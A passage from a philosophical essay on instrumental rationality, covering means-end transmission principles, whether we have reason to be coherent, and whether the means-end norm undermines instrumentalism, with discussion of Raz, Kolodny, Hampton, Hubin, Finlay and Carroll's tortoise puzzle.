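Both have weaker versions, in which a reason to do E gives you either an equally strong reason to do M or just some reason to do M.

The principle about sufficient means fails. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska, and could get there by flying or by taking free passage on a merchant ship. If the flight costs more than you would earn, you ought not to fly. Perhaps you still have *some* reason to fly, which the cost outweighs. Raz's Facilitative Principle allows for this. On this principle, if you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have a reason to follow each possible plan that would help you do it, but no reason to follow more than one. *Instrumental Mythology* (Schroeder 2005) gives the example of a shop that sells two brands of milk. If you ought to buy milk, it doesn't follow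 that you ought to buy brand A, but on Raz's view you have a reason to buy each brand.

Other cases make even this look too generous. Broome points out that you could relieve your hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing yourself, and it sounds wrong to say that you have any reason to kill yourself. Necessary means raise a similar problem. Suppose you have reason to improve your college's policy, but this requires unanimous approval and one old don resists every change, so you would have to kill him. It sounds wrong to say that you have a reason to do so. The "ought" version of the principle about necessary means may survive this case, because if improving the policy requires murder, then presumably it is not true that you ought to improve it.

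Raz accepts that there are reasons in such cases, and Schroeder tries to explain why they sound like no reasons at all. On his account, when people mention a reason, they normally suggest that it is worth taking into account. His claim that you have a reason to eat your car sounds plainly false, but it sounds a little less absurd once he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and that this is about as poor as reasons get. Rippon would rather take our first reactions at face value. He thinks you can have a reason to tell a joke at dinner without having any reason to tell a racist one. The car example shows that we are poor at noticing very weak reasons, but not that every way of doing something worthwhile has a weak reason in its favour.

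Some cases are hard to explain in Schroeder's way, because the supposed reason isn't hidden by a weightier one. Suppose a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the pain. Adding Drug 2 would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain instead. Giving Drug 2 would help bring about the relief, but it would be pointless. However small the drawback of giving it, that drawback seems enough to decide against it, which suggests there was no reason to give it.

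Trouble also arises when we apply the principles more than once. Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. The principles therefore give him reason to bake a loaf, and applying them again gives him reason to bake a giant loaf that uses up the flour he needs for the cake. A natural repair is to check each means against Kenny's original end of baking both, rather than against the previous step.

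Repeated use of the principles can even produce a reason to do anything at all. Ruth cannot catch the train without doing at least one of catching the train and burning down the station. If doing at least one of them counts as a necessary means to catching the train, she has a reason to do at least one of them. Burning down the station would be sufficient for that, so she has a reason to burn it down. Raz's answer, which Schroeder endorses, is to distinguish ways of doing something from things that merely follow from doing it. That seems right, since doing at least one of the two follows from catching the train but isn't a way of catching it.

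The hardest case for the principle about necessary means comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which he can do only if he accepts the invitation. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same situation but would very probably write the review. It seems that Dispatch ought to accept and Procrastinate perhaps ought not to, even though accepting is a necessary means for both.

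Kiesewetter objects that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, then he can't do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter therefore suggests that we might keep the principle and say that Procrastinate ought to accept. This is reasonable advice for Procrastinate, who could still write the review if he chose, but worse advice for an editor deciding whether to invite him.

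### Whether bootstrapping returns

Raz argues that these principles reintroduce bootstrapping even if the requirement is wide-scope. If Jo has a reason to avoid intending the murder without intending the means, she can comply with it either by intending to use the cleaver or by giving up her intention to murder. By Raz's reasoning, she then has a reason to do each, including a reason to intend to use the cleaver.

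Rippon notices that Jo's actual intention plays no part in this argument. If the argument worked, everyone would have reasons to take the means to every *possible* end. In Way's example, you would have a reason to intend to hire an assassin simply because hiring one was necessary for killing the president, even if you had no wish to kill anybody.

Rippon thinks the mistake comes from the word "or". The instructions on a ready meal may say to microwave it for four minutes or bake it for thirty, and we take this to mean that either will do. But a reason against a combination doesn't mean that any way of avoiding it will do. Suppose everyone has a reason to speak the local language wherever they are. Then someone in England has a reason to speak French *if* in France. It doesn't follow that, while in England, they have a reason to speak French, or a reason to stay out of France. This is a convincing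 reply to Raz, and it also counts against the Facilitative Principle.

Ends that a person can't give up are harder to deal with. Way imagines a smoker who is psychologically incapable of dropping his intention to smoke, and who must buy cigarettes in order to smoke. If he ought to be coherent, and he can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes, then by the principle about necessary means he ought to intend to buy them. But perhaps he ought not to smoke at all. Rippon's point about "or" doesn't help, because the smoker has only one way to be coherent.

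Broome suggested to Way that cases like Procrastinate's already refute the principle. In one such case, you ought to see the doctor and need a day off work to do it, but you would spend the day watching television. Way replies that the smoker's case needs only a weaker principle, about means that are both necessary and sufficient. Taking the day off isn't sufficient, because you still wouldn't see the doctor, whereas intending to buy cigarettes is enough to make the smoker coherent.

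Way's own answer is that a reason for an attitude is not always a reason to take the means to having it. Evidence that a bridge is unsafe is a reason to believe that it is unsafe. If a stubborn engineer could come to believe this only by visiting a hypnotist, that would not make the evidence a reason to visit one. Way thinks the smoker's reason to be coherent is similar, because it comes from the fact that smoking requires buying cigarettes, not from any benefit of being coherent. Bratman suggests instead that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that this reason lapses when we can't revise our ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises the difficulty that a person who doesn't know his end is fixed may still deliberate carefully and then decide on the means, which looks like self-government.

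A simpler solution is to replace "ought" with "rationality requires", as Broome came to do. Nothing then follows about what the smoker ought to intend, unless people always ought to do what rationality requires of them. But this change also makes the narrow-scope reading less absurd. It no longer implies that Jo ought to intend to use a cleaver, only that rationality requires her to, given her plan. The better objection to the narrow-scope reading is then that Jo can fully correct her incoherence by giving up the murder. On the wide-scope reading, doing so complies with the requirement, whereas on the narrow-scope reading it only stops the requirement from applying to her.

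## Whether we have reason to be means-end coherent

If Ruth intends to be in York by noon but doesn't intend to catch the only train that will get her there in time, she seems to make a mistake even if she has no reason to go. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a reason to avoid such mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two claims that a good answer should explain. The Violation Claim is that anyone who is means-end incoherent violates some requirement. The Satisfaction Claim is that anyone who avoids or escapes incoherence satisfies some requirement, however she does it. Suppose Ruth ought to go to the wedding, but becomes coherent by deciding to stay at home. She has made the wrong choice, but according to the Satisfaction Claim she has still satisfied a requirement.

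### Raz on the myth of instrumental rationality

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that philosophers have conflated two unrelated things. One is the reasons people have to take the means to an end, which come from the end's value and exist whether or not people have adopted the end. In Raz's example, Annabel cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old, but she still has a reason to buy food for the child. Adopting an evil end, as Jo does, creates no reason to take the means to it.

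The other is a standard for how well a person's rational capacities work. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz says the fault lies in the process that should have led her from the end to the means. He calls it an executive defect, which makes her less effective as an agent. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to correct the result, since the same defect would have been fortunate if she had been planning a murder.

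Raz adds that this standard applies to ends as well as means. A teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well, but doesn't, shows weakness of will about an end. If he does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but never writes any, he shows the same weakness about a means. Chronic indecision can also keep people from adopting an end or from pursuing one. Raz concludes that no distinct form of rationality governs the relation between means and ends.

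This last step is too quick, because one cause can produce two different faults, as when laziness makes someone both late and untidy. Raz's doubts about whether we have reason to be coherent are harder to dismiss. Sylvan observes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that they turned out to be special cases of a broader worry about every kind of coherence, including consistency among beliefs.

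The main objection to Raz is that we both assess incoherent people and tell them that they have to change something, and we feel the same pressure when we notice incoherence in ourselves. By contrast, an optician who tells a man that his eyes are weak isn't telling him to change his mind about anything.

### Looking for a mistake in the separate attitudes

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord try to explain this pressure without adding a special reason to be coherent. On their view, an incoherent person must have responded wrongly to some reason she has independently of coherence. Suppose the madman who wants a nuclear war intends to start one and believes that he must intend to launch a missile, but doesn't intend to. His mistake is intending to start a war, whereas Ruth's is not intending to catch the train, and someone else's might be a badly founded belief about what the end requires.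 If every incoherent person makes at least one of these three mistakes, the reasons people already have explain the pressure, and no further reason to be coherent is needed.

Free choices test this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper who ought to take a can of beans and has two equally good cans to choose from. Suppose he intends to take the one on the left and knows that he must step left to reach it, but doesn't intend to step left. He may intend to take the left-hand can, since it is as good as the other, and his belief about the step is correct. He doesn't have to intend to step left, since he could just as well take the can on the right. Each attitude seems permissible, but the combination is incoherent.

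Kolodny and Lord have both suggested that adopting the end can change the shopper's reasons. On this view, he ought to step left once he has decided on the left-hand can, although he previously had no more reason to step left than right. The will would then have a surprising power to create reasons. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang asks how willing alone could do this and finds the existing explanations inadequate. The title of Jason Kay's *The Normative Insignificance of the Will* (2025) describes the opposite position, that willing something adds nothing to the case for it.

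Raz offers a compromise on which a person's goals can affect his reasons, but only if those goals are worthwhile. Buying a rare stamp usually has no point for someone who doesn't collect stamps, but it has a point for a collector if collecting stamps is worthwhile. A murderer's plan, however, doesn't give him a reason to buy poison. This view is plausible for a hobby someone has pursued for years, but it is much less plausible that a shopper has more reason to take one of two identical cans because he settled on it a second ago.

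Kiesewetter's own reply, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip report, appeals to waste. A person who keeps an intention that he won't carry out is liable to spend time and effort on it for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia develops a similar thought into an argument about combinations of intentions:

1. If the shopper doesn't intend to step left, he ought to believe that he doesn't.
2. He also ought to believe that he will get the left-hand can only if he intends to step left.
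3. So he ought to believe that he won't get it.
4. In that case he has no reason to intend to get it, since intending to would be pointless.
5. There is always some reason not to have an intention, because having one has costs.

It follows that intending neither the end nor the means would be better than intending only the end, and intending both might be better still. The argument doesn't settle which can the shopper should take, but it explains why intending only the end is never his best option.

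This deals with the beans example, but it has two problems. The first step assumes that people ought to know what they don't intend, yet someone can easily fail to notice that he never made up his mind. The explanation also seems to identify the wrong fault. Jo, who plans a murder but ignores the cleaver she believes she needs, may be wasting her energy, but that hardly seems to be what is muddled about her.

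The Satisfaction Claim is harder to defend. Suppose Ruth ought to intend both to be in York and to catch the train, and ought to believe that only the train will get her there. She becomes coherent by giving up both her intention to be in York and her belief about the train. She now has none of the attitudes she ought to have, so on this view it is hard to see what requirement she has satisfied. A defender might answer that being coherent is a necessary condition of having the right attitudes, and she has met that condition. But if that counts as satisfying a requirement, then a man who ought to post a letter satisfies one by burning it, because either posting or burning the letter is a necessary condition of posting it.

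Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that coherence can't be a matter of responding to reasons of any kind. The case of the two murderers supports them. The clever murderer and the obtuse one both ignore the reasons against killing, so this can't explain why only the obtuse one is incoherent. Kiesewetter can reply that only the obtuse murderer has attitudes that guarantee a mistake *whatever* his reasons are. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why the guarantee should matter to someone who has already made the mistake.

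### What the incoherent person already believes

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny asks what reason we have to be coherent and concludes that the authority of rational requirements is only apparent. He thinks that when we tell someone that rationality requires something of her, we are pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do. If Ruth believes that she ought to catch the train, our criticism will have force for her because it appeals to her own opinion. If that opinion is wrong, she has no reason to comply, though it will seem to her that she does.

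Kolodny needs a further step to cover Ruth if she has no opinion about whether she ought to catch the train. An incoherent person can usually notice that she is incoherent, and so see that she ought to change something. She should then work out what to change. Once she reaches a view, she is irrational if she ignores it.

Kiesewetter and Worsnop object that people can be means-end incoherent without any conflict between their attitudes and their beliefs about reasons. They also point out that the criticism seems to matter to the people making it, not just to the person they criticise. If Ruth's friends call her irrational, they seem to be doing more than reporting her own opinions.

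A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia seems to me decisive against this as a complete account. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it, but she doesn't yet intend to poison it. She knows that she ought to give up the plan, but decides to poison the coffee instead. Her decision goes against her own judgment about what she has reason to do, so on Kolodny's account she has satisfied nothing. Yet she now intends the means she believes her end requires, which she didn't before, and the Satisfaction Claim was meant to capture this.

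### Self-governance

Others look for a reason to be coherent as such. A reason to be *disposed* to be coherent is not enough. Someone may have reason to make a habit of locking the front door, but no reason to lock it when the house is on fire. Kolodny even doubts that the disposition is useful, since people can become coherent by dropping good ends as easily as by taking the means to them.

Michael Bratman's appeal to self-governance avoids this problem. He argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, so a person fails to govern herself whenever she is incoherent. He also holds that we have reason to govern ourselves for its own sake.

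But a reason can be outweighed, whereas the Violation Claim holds without exception. Suppose a millionaire will give a fortune to charity if Ruth stays incoherent for one minute. Her reason to govern herself is surely weaker than her reason to help the charity, but her incoherence during that minute would still be irrational. Even if Bratman is right that we always have some reason to be coherent, he hasn't explained why coherence is a requirement.

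It is also unclear how such a reason could bear on belief. Ruth could restore coherence by ceasing to believe that only the train will get her there in time, but the value of self-governance is not evidence against that belief. Worsnip responds that considerations of coherence are reasons to deliberate in certain ways, rather than reasons for particular attitudes. On this view, when Ruth decides what to do, she should rule out going to York without intending to catch the train. Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to deliberate in this way, which is unlikely to satisfy someone who already doubts that coherence matters.

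Perhaps the demand for a reason on every occasion is too strict. Lisa Bastian's *The Normativity of Rationality* (2025) is subtitled *An Imperfect Duty to Be Coherent*. Philosophers usually call a duty imperfect if it leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it, as the duty to help others does. Such a duty would suit people, who can't keep all their attitudes in order all the time. But someone can pass up a chance to help a stranger without violating the duty to help, whereas Ruth seems to have gone wrong this morning even if she is coherent for the rest of the week.

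### Whether the mistake is one of belief

Cognitivists about practical rationality, who include Gilbert Harman, Velleman and Setiya, think that the requirement on intentions comes from requirements on beliefs. In its simplest form, the theory starts from the premise that if you intend to do something, you believe that you will do it. Ruth therefore believes the first of these propositions. She also believes the second, and together they entail the third:

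1. I will be in York by noon.
2. I will be in York by noon only if I intend to catch the nine o'clock train.
3. I intend to catch the nine o'clock train.

If rationality requires people to accept what obviously follows from their beliefs, Ruth must either believe the third proposition or stop believing one of the others. If she stops believing the first, she no longer intends to be in York, and if she stops believing the second, she no longer thinks that she needs to intend to catch the train. Either change removes her incoherence, so the theory accounts for two of the three ways she could remove it.

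The remaining possibility is harder for cognitivists to rule out, because you can believe that you intend something without intending it. Ruth might wrongly believe that she intends to catch the train, and then her beliefs would be coherent but her intentions would not. Setiya replies that a false belief about one's own intentions is irrational. But false beliefs are not normally irrational just because they are false, so cognitivists need to explain why this kind is different.

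Bratman's absent-minded cyclist casts doubt on the premise itself. He intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he doesn't believe that he will, because he knows that he tends to go on autopilot once he is riding. Suppose he also believes that he will reach the bookshop only if he now intends to take a different road, and he doesn't intend to take it. He is then as incoherent as Ruth, but the derivation cannot begin because he doesn't believe that he will stop.

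Wallace (2001) uses a weaker premise, that people who intend to do something believe it is *possible* that they will. The cyclist does believe this. If Ruth is right about what she intends, she believes that it is possible for her to be in York by noon, that this is possible only if she intends to catch the train, and that she doesn't intend to catch it. These beliefs can't all be true. But the weaker premise doesn't explain why it is incoherent to intend both to go to tonight's game and not to go, since someone can consistently believe that each is possible.

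Raz doubts that Wallace has found the real fault even in Ruth's case. Believing that an impossible project is possible is usually bad because you may waste your efforts on it. But Raz remarks that the incoherent person's supposed problem "appears to be his saving grace," since he isn't making any effort.

On the weakest version of cognitivism, intending to do something only rules out believing that you won't do it. Ruth can usually tell what she intends, so she has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to catch the train. If she just follows the evidence, she should conclude that she won't be in York, and so give up intending to be there. But she could also decide to catch the train, and she wouldn't be inferring that decision from evidence. So a theory that treats her problem as one about evidence leaves out the most natural solution.

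Even a successful derivation would leave open whether we have reason to keep our beliefs consistent. An author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains some errors. Her beliefs can't all be true, but many philosophers think she is perfectly reasonable. Raz goes further and denies that we have any reason to avoid contradictory beliefs as such. When we discover a contradiction, we learn that one of our beliefs is false, but not which one, and we may lose too much by giving them all up.

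### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

Brunero's explanation is partly practical, because it appeals to the success of intentions as well as beliefs. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. If Ruth is right that she will get to York only if she intends to catch the train, she won't get there without that intention. So either her belief is false or her intention to get to York will fail. This explains why we can see that she is incoherent without knowing anything about the wedding, and why any of the three ways out removes the problem.

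The modest author is a difficulty here too, since her beliefs can't all succeed either. Perhaps a large set of beliefs can tolerate a failure that a single plan can't. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) raise a different objection to theories of this type. Such theories count attitudes as coherent whenever they are not incoherent, so they don't distinguish attitudes that support one another from unrelated ones. Ruth's intention to be in York doesn't clash with her belief that whales are mammals, but the two don't support each other as her intention to be in York and an intention to catch the train would.

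Field (2025), in *Is Incoherence Always Incoherent?*, proposes that attitudes are incoherent when they are unintelligible given the concepts in play. This proposal fits the man who sits singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel, since we can't make sense of someone who intends to live but calmly ignores the only way to survive. It may also describe our reaction to Jo better than talk of wasted effort does.

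However, Brunero's explanation and Field's analysis do more to clarify what incoherence is than to show why anyone should avoid it. Neither gives Jo a reason to become coherent, since it is good that her plan is bound to fail, and she has no obvious duty to make herself intelligible.

### What this means for instrumentalists

I think the doubts about authority are well founded. Raz and Brunero can explain what is wrong with an incoherent person, but nobody has found a reason for coherence that applies on every occasion and is strong enough to support a requirement.

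Desire-based theorists can accept this, because they don't appeal to coherence to explain Ruth's reason to catch the train. They can even use Kiesewetter and Lord's strategy. If the smoker who wants health above all intends to smoke but doesn't intend to buy the cigarettes he needs, they can say his mistake is intending to smoke. They will still have trouble with the case in which the shopper wants both cans of beans equally.

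The result is worse for instrumentalists who identify practical rationality with coherence among intentions. They can say that the man on the windowsill is malfunctioning, but to tell him why he should climb out, they have to appeal to something else, such as his desire to live or the value of his life. Their view also no longer seems to fit a scientific picture of the world better than their opponents' views do. If we can't say why anyone should be means-end coherent, that requirement is no safer a starting point than the requirements on final ends that instrumentalists reject.

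## Whether the means-end norm refutes instrumentalism from within

Instrumentalists don't tell people what to want, but they do tell everyone to take the means to their ends. Some rationalists think this position is inconsistent. If "take the means to your ends" is a norm, a rule about what people ought to do, and it binds people whatever they want, then instrumentalists rely on the same sort of norm they reject for ends.

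### One norm that binds whatever you want

Jean Hampton gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Authority of Reason* (1998). In outline:

1. People ought to take the means to their ends.
2. This norm binds people whatever they happen to want.
3. So there is at least one norm whose authority does not depend on desires.
4. Anyone who accepts one such norm has no principled ground for refusing others, such as norms that require or forbid final ends.
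5. So instrumentalists have no principled ground for refusing norms about final ends.

If Ruth loses interest in York, she no longer has to catch the nine o'clock train. But the norm that she ought to take the means to her ends still applies to her, and it would apply equally if she wanted to go to Leeds. According to *Against all reason* (Finlay 2009), rationalists conclude that the norm's authority can't come from any of her particular desires, because it applies whichever desires she has.

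It is doubtful that accepting one norm that binds everybody commits an instrumentalist to accepting others. Instrumentalism is only the view that reason does not assess final ends, and a person can hold it while accepting a means-end norm that binds everybody. But many instrumentalists reject norms about ends because they think nothing in the world could bind people regardless of their desires, which was J. L. Mackie's objection to categorical norms, and they can't consistently give this reason and keep the means-end norm.

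Hampton's argument therefore defeats one popular argument for instrumentalism, but not instrumentalism itself. An instrumentalist might reply that the means-end norm concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together, and that nobody has found a comparable way to show that a coin collector should have preferred stamps. Rationalists can dispute this, but they need an argument about ends to do so, and the existence of a norm about means does not provide one.

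Comparing the norms can also lead to nihilism, the view that there are no practical reasons, which neither side wants. According to *Practical Nihilism*, Korsgaard places instrumentalism between nihilism and the view that some reasons are categorical. She argues that whatever moves people from nihilism to instrumentalism should also move them to accept categorical reasons, and that a nihilist can match any objection an instrumentalist brings against a Kantian with one against the instrumentalist. If she is right, instrumentalism is an awkward position to hold, but someone who agrees could as easily become a nihilist as accept categorical reasons.

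### The missing first reason

A related objection concerns where reasons start, since transmission only passes them from ends to means. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, sets out the problem as three claims that instrumentalists seem to accept:

- Practical reason endorses things only because they are instrumental to the agent's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
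- Ends are not rational or irrational in themselves.

Together these claims imply that practical reason never endorses anything. An instrumentalist could add that people ought to pursue their ends, but that principle isn't about means, and she would have to defend it. Korsgaard concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that we can be required to take means only if some norms direct us to adopt certain ends.

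Hubin instead rejects the claim that ends need reasons behind them, and explains why with an analogy from the philosophy of law. Legal positivists hold that law is entirely a human product. On their view, a statute is valid if somebody enacted it in accordance with a more basic law, which may in turn owe its validity to one more basic still. The chain has to end somewhere. Hans Kelsen called the law at the end the *Grundnorm*, or basic norm. He thought that it too had to be valid, and said that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought the question of its validity doesn't arise. The most basic rule of a legal system determines what counts as valid within the system, and people simply accept it. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris. Because the bar was then the ultimate test of every measurement in metres, it would be confused to say that we assume it is correct but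 can't prove it.

On Hubin's view, Ruth's valuing her sister's wedding is like Hart's basic rule. It is a brute fact about her psychology, neither rational nor irrational in itself. Catching the train is rationally advisable for her because it is properly related to what she values, and that is all being rationally advisable is. Her end can therefore give her a reason without needing a reason of its own.

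Warren Quinn doubted that a state of mind could give someone a reason to act. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off, and he could not see how it would give him even a weak reason to turn one on. Hubin agrees about the radios, but replies that being disposed to do something is different from valuing it. People who tend to fall asleep at department meetings don't thereby value sleeping there. He suspects that Quinn would have been no happier if the state had also included pleasure in playing radios and regret at missed opportunities. If so, Quinn's real complaint was about where reasons come from, and Hubin gives it the same answer as before.

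This answer has a drawback, which Hubin openly accepts. When he says that people have a reason to do something, he means only that doing it promotes their ends, and he is not yet advising them to do it. He would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

Hubin's theory is consistent and does not rely on a hidden norm about ends. But it makes instrumentalism much less of a threat to rival views. If legal validity is the model, other standards can be groundless too. A moralist could say that being morally required just is being properly related to the interests of everyone affected, and that this needs no further ground either. Hubin can reply that Ruth has a special relationship to her own values, which she may not have to other people's interests. That helps to explain why she will usually care about what would serve her values, but not why only that should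 count as practical reason.

### Whether there is any such norm

Hampton assumes that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Finlay accepts that people have reasons to pursue the means to their ends, but denies that a general norm lies behind these reasons. He thinks a genuine norm must pass two tests: it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it, and it must be possible to violate it. *Against All Reason* surveys the versions offered by Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard, and concludes that none passes both tests.

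Suppose the norm tells people to take the means that are *in fact* necessary. If the railway has moved Ruth's train to half past eight without telling anyone, she violates the norm by turning up for nine, but we can't reasonably expect her to do anything else. Suppose instead that the norm tells people to intend the means they *believe* necessary, or else give up the end. We can reasonably expect people to follow this norm, but Finlay argues that nobody can violate it.

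A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, the collection that contains the paper, reconstructs Finlay's argument. If you intend an end, you intend to do whatever is necessary to achieve it. In a sense, then, you already intend the necessary means, but only under the description "whatever is necessary". You might not yet intend the particular thing that is necessary. Finlay tries to close this gap with an example in which he is trying to spot a kitten and believes he has to turn on the light to do so. As long as he believes this, his efforts to do whatever is necessary will be directed at turning on the light, and in his view that is all it takes to intend to turn it on.

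The reviewer objects that Finlay will direct his efforts at the light only if he connects his intention with his belief, which is what the norm requires. He could be determined to find the kitten and know about the light, yet fail to connect the two. This objection seems right. Broome's man on the windowsill of the burning hotel appears not to make this connection, and Finlay would have to say that the man does not really intend to live.

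The test of possible violation is open to question, because a norm can guide people even on an occasion when they can't violate it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, volunteers believed that pressing a button gave another person electric shocks, when in fact it hurt nobody. A volunteer who refused to press it because it is wrong to harm innocent people was following that norm, though pressing the button would not have violated it. Hubin does see why people find the test attractive. In *The Little Prince*, a king who claims to rule the stars consults an almanac and promises to command the sunset at the time it lists. His orders govern nothing, because he fits them to what is going to happen anyway.

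Finlay can accept this example, because people do violate the norm against harming the innocent on other occasions, whereas he thinks nobody ever violates the means-end norm. But a single real case like the man on the windowsill would refute that claim.

In place of the general norm, *Against All Reason* proposes that each desire for an end gives rise to its own requirement to pursue the means. Ruth's desire to see her sister married requires her to set out for York, and this requirement doesn't depend on a further norm of acting on her desires. In *Motivation to the Means* (2008), Finlay adds that wanting an end partly consists in being motivated towards what one believes to be the means. If he is right, we don't need a separate faculty of reason to explain why Ruth feels drawn to the station. She might still stay at home, since another motive could be stronger.

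A rationalist will reply that "every desire requires its owner to pursue the means" sounds like the general norm again. Finlay can answer that not every true generalisation is a rule. Every widow has lost a spouse, for example, but no rule requires it. However, that generalisation is true because of what "widow" means. If requirements follow from desires in a similar way, Finlay's position is close to Hubin's, and Finlay too will have to explain why this kind of requirement should matter more than others.

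### Rules of inference and the tortoise

Another reply to Hampton compares the means-end norm to a rule of logic. Modus ponens, which allows us to infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", holds for everyone, whatever they believe, but a person can accept it without thinking that logic also determines which premises to start from. *Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998) replies to Hampton that instrumental reasoning is no more metaphysically problematic than deductive reasoning, and that we can explain in a similarly naturalistic way why instrumental reasoning motivates people.

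The comparison shows that instrumentalists have no *special* burden of justification, but it doesn't favour them over rationalists. Reasoning well about what to believe takes more than logic. A man who thinks the moon is made of cheese, and consistently accepts everything that follows from this, has still ignored the evidence. Rationalists think that something bears on our ends as evidence bears on our beliefs, and the existence of rules of inference gives us no reason to deny it.

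An instrumentalist might instead say that the norm binds only people who want to be rational. The norm would then depend on a desire, though one that nearly everyone has. A puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 helps to show what is wrong with this suggestion.

In Carroll's dialogue, Achilles and a tortoise discuss an argument from geometry. Its premises are that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It follows that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts the premises but asks why he has to accept the conclusion. Achilles offers him an extra premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever, because the tortoise already has all the premises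 he needs and refuses to draw the inference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical version of the puzzle. Suppose Ruth intends to be in York and believes that to get there she has to intend to catch the train, but refuses to draw any practical conclusion. A friend persuades her to adopt another end, being instrumentally rational. Intending to catch the train would serve this end too. But Ruth doesn't apply instrumental rationality to the ends she already has, and she won't apply it to the new one either. Adding a third end, pursuing the second, would be useless for the same reason.

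The same difficulty arises if we try to explain the norm's authority by a desire to be rational. That desire gives Ruth a reason to catch the train only if people have reason to take the means to what they want, which is what the desire was supposed to explain. So if there is a general means-end norm, Hampton seems right that its authority doesn't come from a desire to comply with it.

### What the puzzle proves

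Peter Railton (1997) uses the puzzle against a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He thinks she is asking whether being rational would serve her ends, so she is already committed to instrumental rationality. If she says this commitment is only one more end she could drop, Railton answers that "on pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours."

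The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the sceptic might think of instrumental rationality as a capacity she exercises rather than an end she has. She could then still ask why she should exercise it, just as a man who always finishes other people's sentences can ask whether he should. Raz and Kolodny raise such doubts about coherence without seeming to refute themselves.

James Dreier (2001) concludes, more boldly, that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons", which appears to be a desire-based theory. We can't give Lewis Carroll's tortoise a reason to believe something in the usual way, by getting him to accept premises from which it follows. Likewise, Dreier argues, we can't give reasons for acting to someone who refuses to move from ends to means, so people have to accept instrumental rationality before they can respond to reasons at all.

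This doesn't follow, because we could need means-end reasoning to act on our reasons without it being the source of those reasons. A value-based theorist can agree that a father who never took means to his ends would be unable to act on his reason to protect his child, and still think that the reason comes from the value of the child's life. People may also have reasons they can't respond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the tortoise may have a reason to believe the conclusion simply because the evidence supports it, whether or not he is disposed to infer it. Similarly, the man on the windowsill has a reason to climb out even if he never draws the practical conclusion.

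Means-end reasoning isn't special in the way Dreier's argument needs. Suppose Ruth believes that she ought to visit her father but does not intend to. Persuading her that she also ought to do what she believes she ought to do would be as useless as giving her another end. So the ability to intend what one believes one ought to do seems just as necessary for responding to reasons, at least when someone offers them as advice. By Dreier's reasoning, this ability should have the same special status, even though exercising it is not taking means to ends.

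In 2009, Korsgaard uses the puzzle to argue about the nature of norms. She argues against the realist, who thinks it is a normative fact that we ought to be instrumentally coherent. If Ruth asks why she should apply this fact to her actions, the realist can cite a further fact, that she ought to apply it. But Ruth can ask the same question about that fact, and so on without end. This argument gives instrumentalists no advantage, because Korsgaard intends it to work against realism about other norms too.

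The realist can reply that Ruth's question already has an answer. A normative fact is one that requires people to act in some way, so if she grants that she ought to catch the train and then asks why she should do it, she has not understood what she granted. This reply won't motivate Ruth to catch the train, but a justification doesn't have to motivate someone who refuses to act on it.

### Instrumentalism as the default

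Even if Hampton's argument fails to refute instrumentalism, rationalists may still seem to have more to prove. Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory because it lies in the overlap of all theories of rationality, but he did not think it was the only kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him among those who argue that there must be another. It goes beyond his claim to argue that rationalists accept everything instrumentalists accept and add norms about ends, so we should be instrumentalists until they have justified the extra norms.

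In *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason* (2016), Thomas Schmidt argues that rationalism is not logically stronger than instrumentalism in any sense that shifts the burden of proof. One claim is logically stronger than another if it entails the other but not the reverse. "The burglar was a tall man", for example, is stronger than "the burglar was a man", and so takes more proving. But rationalism does not entail instrumentalism, because the two views contradict each other. Both sides can agree that rationality includes taking means to ends. Instrumentalists add that it includes no standard for final ends, and rationalists add that it includes at least one. The instrumentalists' addition needs support as much as the rationalists' does.

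An instrumentalist may answer that instrumentalism should be preferred by default because it is simpler. But simplicity counts in favour of a theory only if the theory explains the cases as well as its rivals do, and rationalists deny that instrumentalism can explain what is wrong with the madman who wants a nuclear war. Simplicity would also favour nihilism over instrumentalism, since the nihilist accepts even fewer norms.

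There may also be less agreement than Nozick's remark suggests. Everyone can agree that Jo is muddled, but desire-based theorists and Raz disagree about whether wanting to kill would give her any reason to use the cleaver. Hubin and Finlay therefore cannot assume that everyone accepts their claim that people's ends or desires give them reasons.

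## Korsgaard's argument that means require rational ends

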